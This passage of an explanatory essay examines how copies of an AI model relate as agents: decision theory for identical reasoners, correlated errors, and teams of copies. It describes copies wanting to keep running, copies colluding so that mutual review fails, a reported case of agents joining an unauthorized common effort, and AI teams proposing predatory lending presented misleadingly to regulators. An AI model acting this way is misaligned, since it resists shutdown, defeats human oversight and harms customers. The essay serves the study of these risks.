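Now suppose each copy wants to keep running, but there is room for only one. Copying the model has given both the goal "keep me running", but "me" refers to a different copy in each case, so they rank the outcomes differently. The first copy's utility function gives 1 to the outcome in which that copy survives and 0 to the outcome in which the other does. The second copy's function does the reverse. Philosophers call a goal like the fair trial agent-neutral and a goal like one's own survival agent-relative.

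An ordinary instruction can create the same conflict. If the trading firm's owner tells forty copies to maximise the firm's profit, a copy that spots an opportunity has a reason to tell the others. But if she tells each copy to maximise the profit on its own account, the copy that spots the opportunity may have a reason to keep quiet.

Whether two copies compete to survive also depends on what each counts as itself. A copy that identifies with its parameters or character could be satisfied if the other copy survives, but one that identifies with its present conversation could not. Kulveit's list might therefore help predict behaviour as well as choose words. One of his readers suggests that safety researchers try to influence how AI systems conceive of themselves, for example by getting the systems to include people in their idea of themselves.

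Philosophers disagree about whether an exact copy of a person is the same person. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. Shulman notes that the question covered only a future version of the traveller, and not whether she should care about a "copy-sibling", a second copy made from the same original.

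He argues that even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them care about one another. Suppose A creates B and C and cares about them equally. If B can gain 5 units by making C lose 8, a selfish B will do it, leaving the two of them 3 units worse off in total. A would therefore prefer B to care about C as well. This gives A a reason to act before the copying, but it gives a selfish B no reason to change afterwards.

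Unselfish copies may not be safer for everyone else. Shulman imagines two hostile powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its population to retaliation. For people who care about their own survival, that means a 90% chance of death. Copies who care only about their common aims could regard the loss as ordinary turnover, since they could replace the dead as soon as they built new hardware. The fear of dying that can set copies against one another may also keep them from starting a war.

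### Cooperation between identical reasoners

Copies with selfish goals might still cooperate because they reason in the same way. The usual test is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game played once in which each player does better by being uncooperative, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates. Suppose two copies of the trading agent manage separate accounts, and each cares only about its own. Each has a forecast and must decide, without contacting the other, whether to share it. Their profits in thousands of dollars are as follows, with the profit of the copy choosing the row given first:

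| | The other shares | The other withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Withhold | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. Since neither copy can affect the other's choice, each treats the chance that the other will share as a fixed number $q$:

$$EU(\text{share}) = 3q, \qquad EU(\text{withhold}) = 5q + (1-q) = 4q + 1$$

Withholding is better by $1 + q$, whatever $q$ is. Both copies withhold and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

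Evidential decision theory judges an action by how well things can be expected to go, given that one takes it. If the two copies make the same choice with probability $r$, whichever choice that is, then:

$$EU(\text{share}) = 3r, \qquad EU(\text{withhold}) = r + 5(1-r) = 5 - 4r$$

Sharing is better if $r$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. For perfect copies, $r$ is 1, so sharing yields 3 and not sharing yields 1.

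Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also recommends sharing with a perfect copy, but for a different reason. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure and selects the output that would have the best results if produced everywhere the procedure runs. If both copies run the same procedure, they make the same choice, so one can't share while the other withholds.

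Defenders of causal decision theory will reply that each copy would still earn more by withholding, given what the other actually does. They will say that sharers doing better as a pair shows only that the situation rewards a certain kind of reasoner. Critics doubt that a theory is rational if its followers predictably end up with a third of what they could have had. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly over Newcomb's problem, which has a similar structure.

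Kulveit uses the evidential argument to explain how AI systems might coordinate without communicating. He says that if one system predicts that a similar system will take some action, it should treat this as evidence that it will do the same, and the prediction itself becomes a reason to act. But the prediction alone doesn't seem to be enough. In the dilemma, a copy has reason to share only if its own choice changes what it expects the other to do. If it is already certain that the other will share whatever it does itself, it earns more by withholding, even by the evidential theory. Kulveit's point works better for active inference agents, which act to make their own predictions come true.

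Real copies aren't perfect duplicates either. They have different contexts, and developers usually let a model choose its words partly at random. Suppose each copy shares 80% of the time, the two random draws are independent, and both copies know this. Neither copy can then infer anything about the other's draw from its own, and withholding has an expected value of 4.2, compared with 2.4 for sharing. A copy that follows functional decision theory can still conclude that it should share, by treating the probability of sharing as the thing to choose. In this game, the best probability is 100%.

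None of this matters if both copies want the firm to make as much money as possible. The firm earns 6 if both share, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so sharing is better whatever the other copy does. Sharing is therefore the right choice even under causal decision theory, so shared goals support cooperation much more securely than identical reasoning does.

Some safety schemes assume that AI systems will compete, for example when one system checks another. Kulveit suggests trying to fence your right hand against your left with toothpicks. You can stage a fight, but it is hard to have a real one because you know too much about what each hand will do. A reader of Kulveit's essay adds that a model trained to divide tasks among its own copies might learn to cooperate with them, and might keep doing so when someone later uses the copies to check one another. This is speculative, but developers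 could test it by planting a fault in one copy's work and seeing whether another copy reports it as often as a different model does.

AI agents have partly acted as one agent in at least one real case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in contact with each other joined a common effort that nobody had authorized. Most of the activity came from a single internal model, according to Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation.

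### The cost of thinking alike

Being alike may help copies cooperate, but it makes them worse at correcting one another. Suppose a group votes on questions with two possible answers, and each member is right 60% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if the members' errors are independent, the majority is right more often as the group grows. It is right about 65% of the time with three members, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. But if 101 copies all make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

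Most groups are somewhere in between. In a simple model, all 101 members give the same answer to some questions and err independently on the rest:

| Share of questions on which all members answer alike | How often the majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 79% |
| All | 60% |

Each member is right 60% of the time in every row, so testing members one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

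Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues note in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that voting may improve results even among identical agents. Voting, like averaging in the bias-variance study, removes only the errors that vary from run to run. It helps if the model has a 60% chance of being right on each question, but not if it always gets the same 40% of questions wrong.

Shared errors are especially harmful when someone is trying to cause them. If a forged press release fools one copy of the trading agent, it may fool all forty, and they will all sell. One of forty human traders might phone the company to check. Buying agents from several developers would help less than one might expect because, as Kulveit notes, today's leading models have similar training and are even vulnerable to the same attacks.

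Hyland and colleagues recommend building systems from agents with limited powers. For example, no single agent should combine access to private data, material from untrusted websites and an unrestricted ability to send messages. This can limit the damage one deceived copy does. But if the copy that reads websites passes a false claim to the copy that sends messages, the second may believe it for the same reason the first did.

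### A team of copies against a single agent

The most direct evidence on how a team of copies behaves comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same tasks, in which a business aim conflicted with ethics, to one AI agent and to an AI organisation whose members ran on the same model.

Ten of the twelve tasks were for a consultancy. The researchers based them on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each client had a problem that a real company had allegedly solved by breaking the law. In the team, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and an instruction to simulate their deliberations before writing its report.

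The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved one another's code. In one task, the team built a system for recommending news articles, where false stories attracted more views. In the other, it built a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

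Another AI model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and ethics, using a rubric based on Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers counted either views and false articles or costs and missed cases. They scaled all scores from 0 to 1. Because of the rubric, their ethics score mainly measures how well Claude models follow their developer's published principles.

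In one task, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. Working alone, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because it considered this predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in poor areas, offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and presenting the scheme to regulators as wider access to credit. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team averaged 0.8 and 0.35.

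The gaps between team and single agent were much smaller in some settings with the newer Opus 4.5. A positive number means that the team scored higher:

| Setting | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

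On the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the gap between the two settings stayed the same. On the other tasks, the gap nearly closed. Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, had gaps as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini did worse at business in a team because it often failed to format its emails correctly. The effect is therefore real for some models but doesn't hold for teams in general.

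In the consultancy, the single agent refused more often than teams did, which explains part of its higher ethics score. But 78% of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client asked. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found a gap, though a smaller one than the AI grader found. The ethics scores they gave averaged 0.72 for the single agent and 0.38 for teams, compared with the AI grader's 0.85 and 0.42.

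The team's structure mattered little. The researchers sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents, in hierarchies, flat groups, hub-and-spoke networks and random arrangements. Hierarchies and hubs did slightly worse on both scores. The number of agents with instructions to ignore ethics mattered most.

The transcripts suggest why dividing the work mattered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow roles, such as preparing financial projections, just did their assigned work. Some agents with narrow roles ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders. On the news task, one agent had written a fairly balanced ranking program but approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without mentioning that it conflicted with its own program. Agents working alone usually built in explicit safeguards against false stories,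 but teams seldom did.

These agents had the same parameters, yet some objected to a plan while others helped carry it out. Their roles made a large difference to what they did, which counts against treating the parameters as the agent and against assuming that copies with shared values will automatically act on those values together.

Shen and colleagues compare this with human organisations, where barriers to information and badly aligned local incentives cause trouble even among well-meaning people. They also mention what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that somebody else will deal with a problem. The resemblance is plausible, and real companies did get into trouble over conduct like this. But the researchers didn't give the same tasks to human teams, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have done better or worse.

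The comparison may still tell us something about people. A bank employee who ignores a colleague's objections may be thinking of her bonus or her boss. The AI agents had no wages to protect, yet some of them behaved much the same way. So dividing up a task may make a group lose sight of its ethics even without selfish incentives. But an employee whose colleagues stop answering her emails can go to a regulator or a journalist, while an agent in the consultancy could write only to its list of contacts.

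### Four kinds of autonomy in a team of copies

Such a team can have more operational autonomy than any of its members. Each programmer in the software team had to wait for another agent's approval, but no person had to approve anything. A manager who reads that "every change was reviewed" might think the team was closely supervised, when copies of one model did all the reviewing.

It is harder for a group to be independent of its members if they think alike. Forty copies with the same consistent views on every question can't run into the discursive dilemma, because every vote is unanimous and the group's views are the same as each copy's. Different roles and information make independence possible. In the consultancy, a proposal could survive even though some members objected, because the result depended on who wrote to whom and who wrote the final draft.

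Copies are easy to replace. If one of the trading firm's agents crashes, another agent with permission to start new copies can replace it within seconds. This is at most partial self-maintenance, because the team would be maintaining only its membership, not the servers it runs on or the parameters that every new member needs.

Copying doesn't give anyone ownership of a goal. If one copy holds its goal only because of its training and prompt, so do a thousand. A team of copies might still revise its goals in a way that one copy couldn't. Suppose one copy manages a team of forty, decides that the team should stop trading oil, and rewrites the instructions of the other thirty-nine, which then pursue the new aim as readily as the old one. If the forty copies are one agent, that agent has reconsidered and changed its goal. If they are forty agents, the managing copy has done to the others roughly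 what the dean did to Beth.
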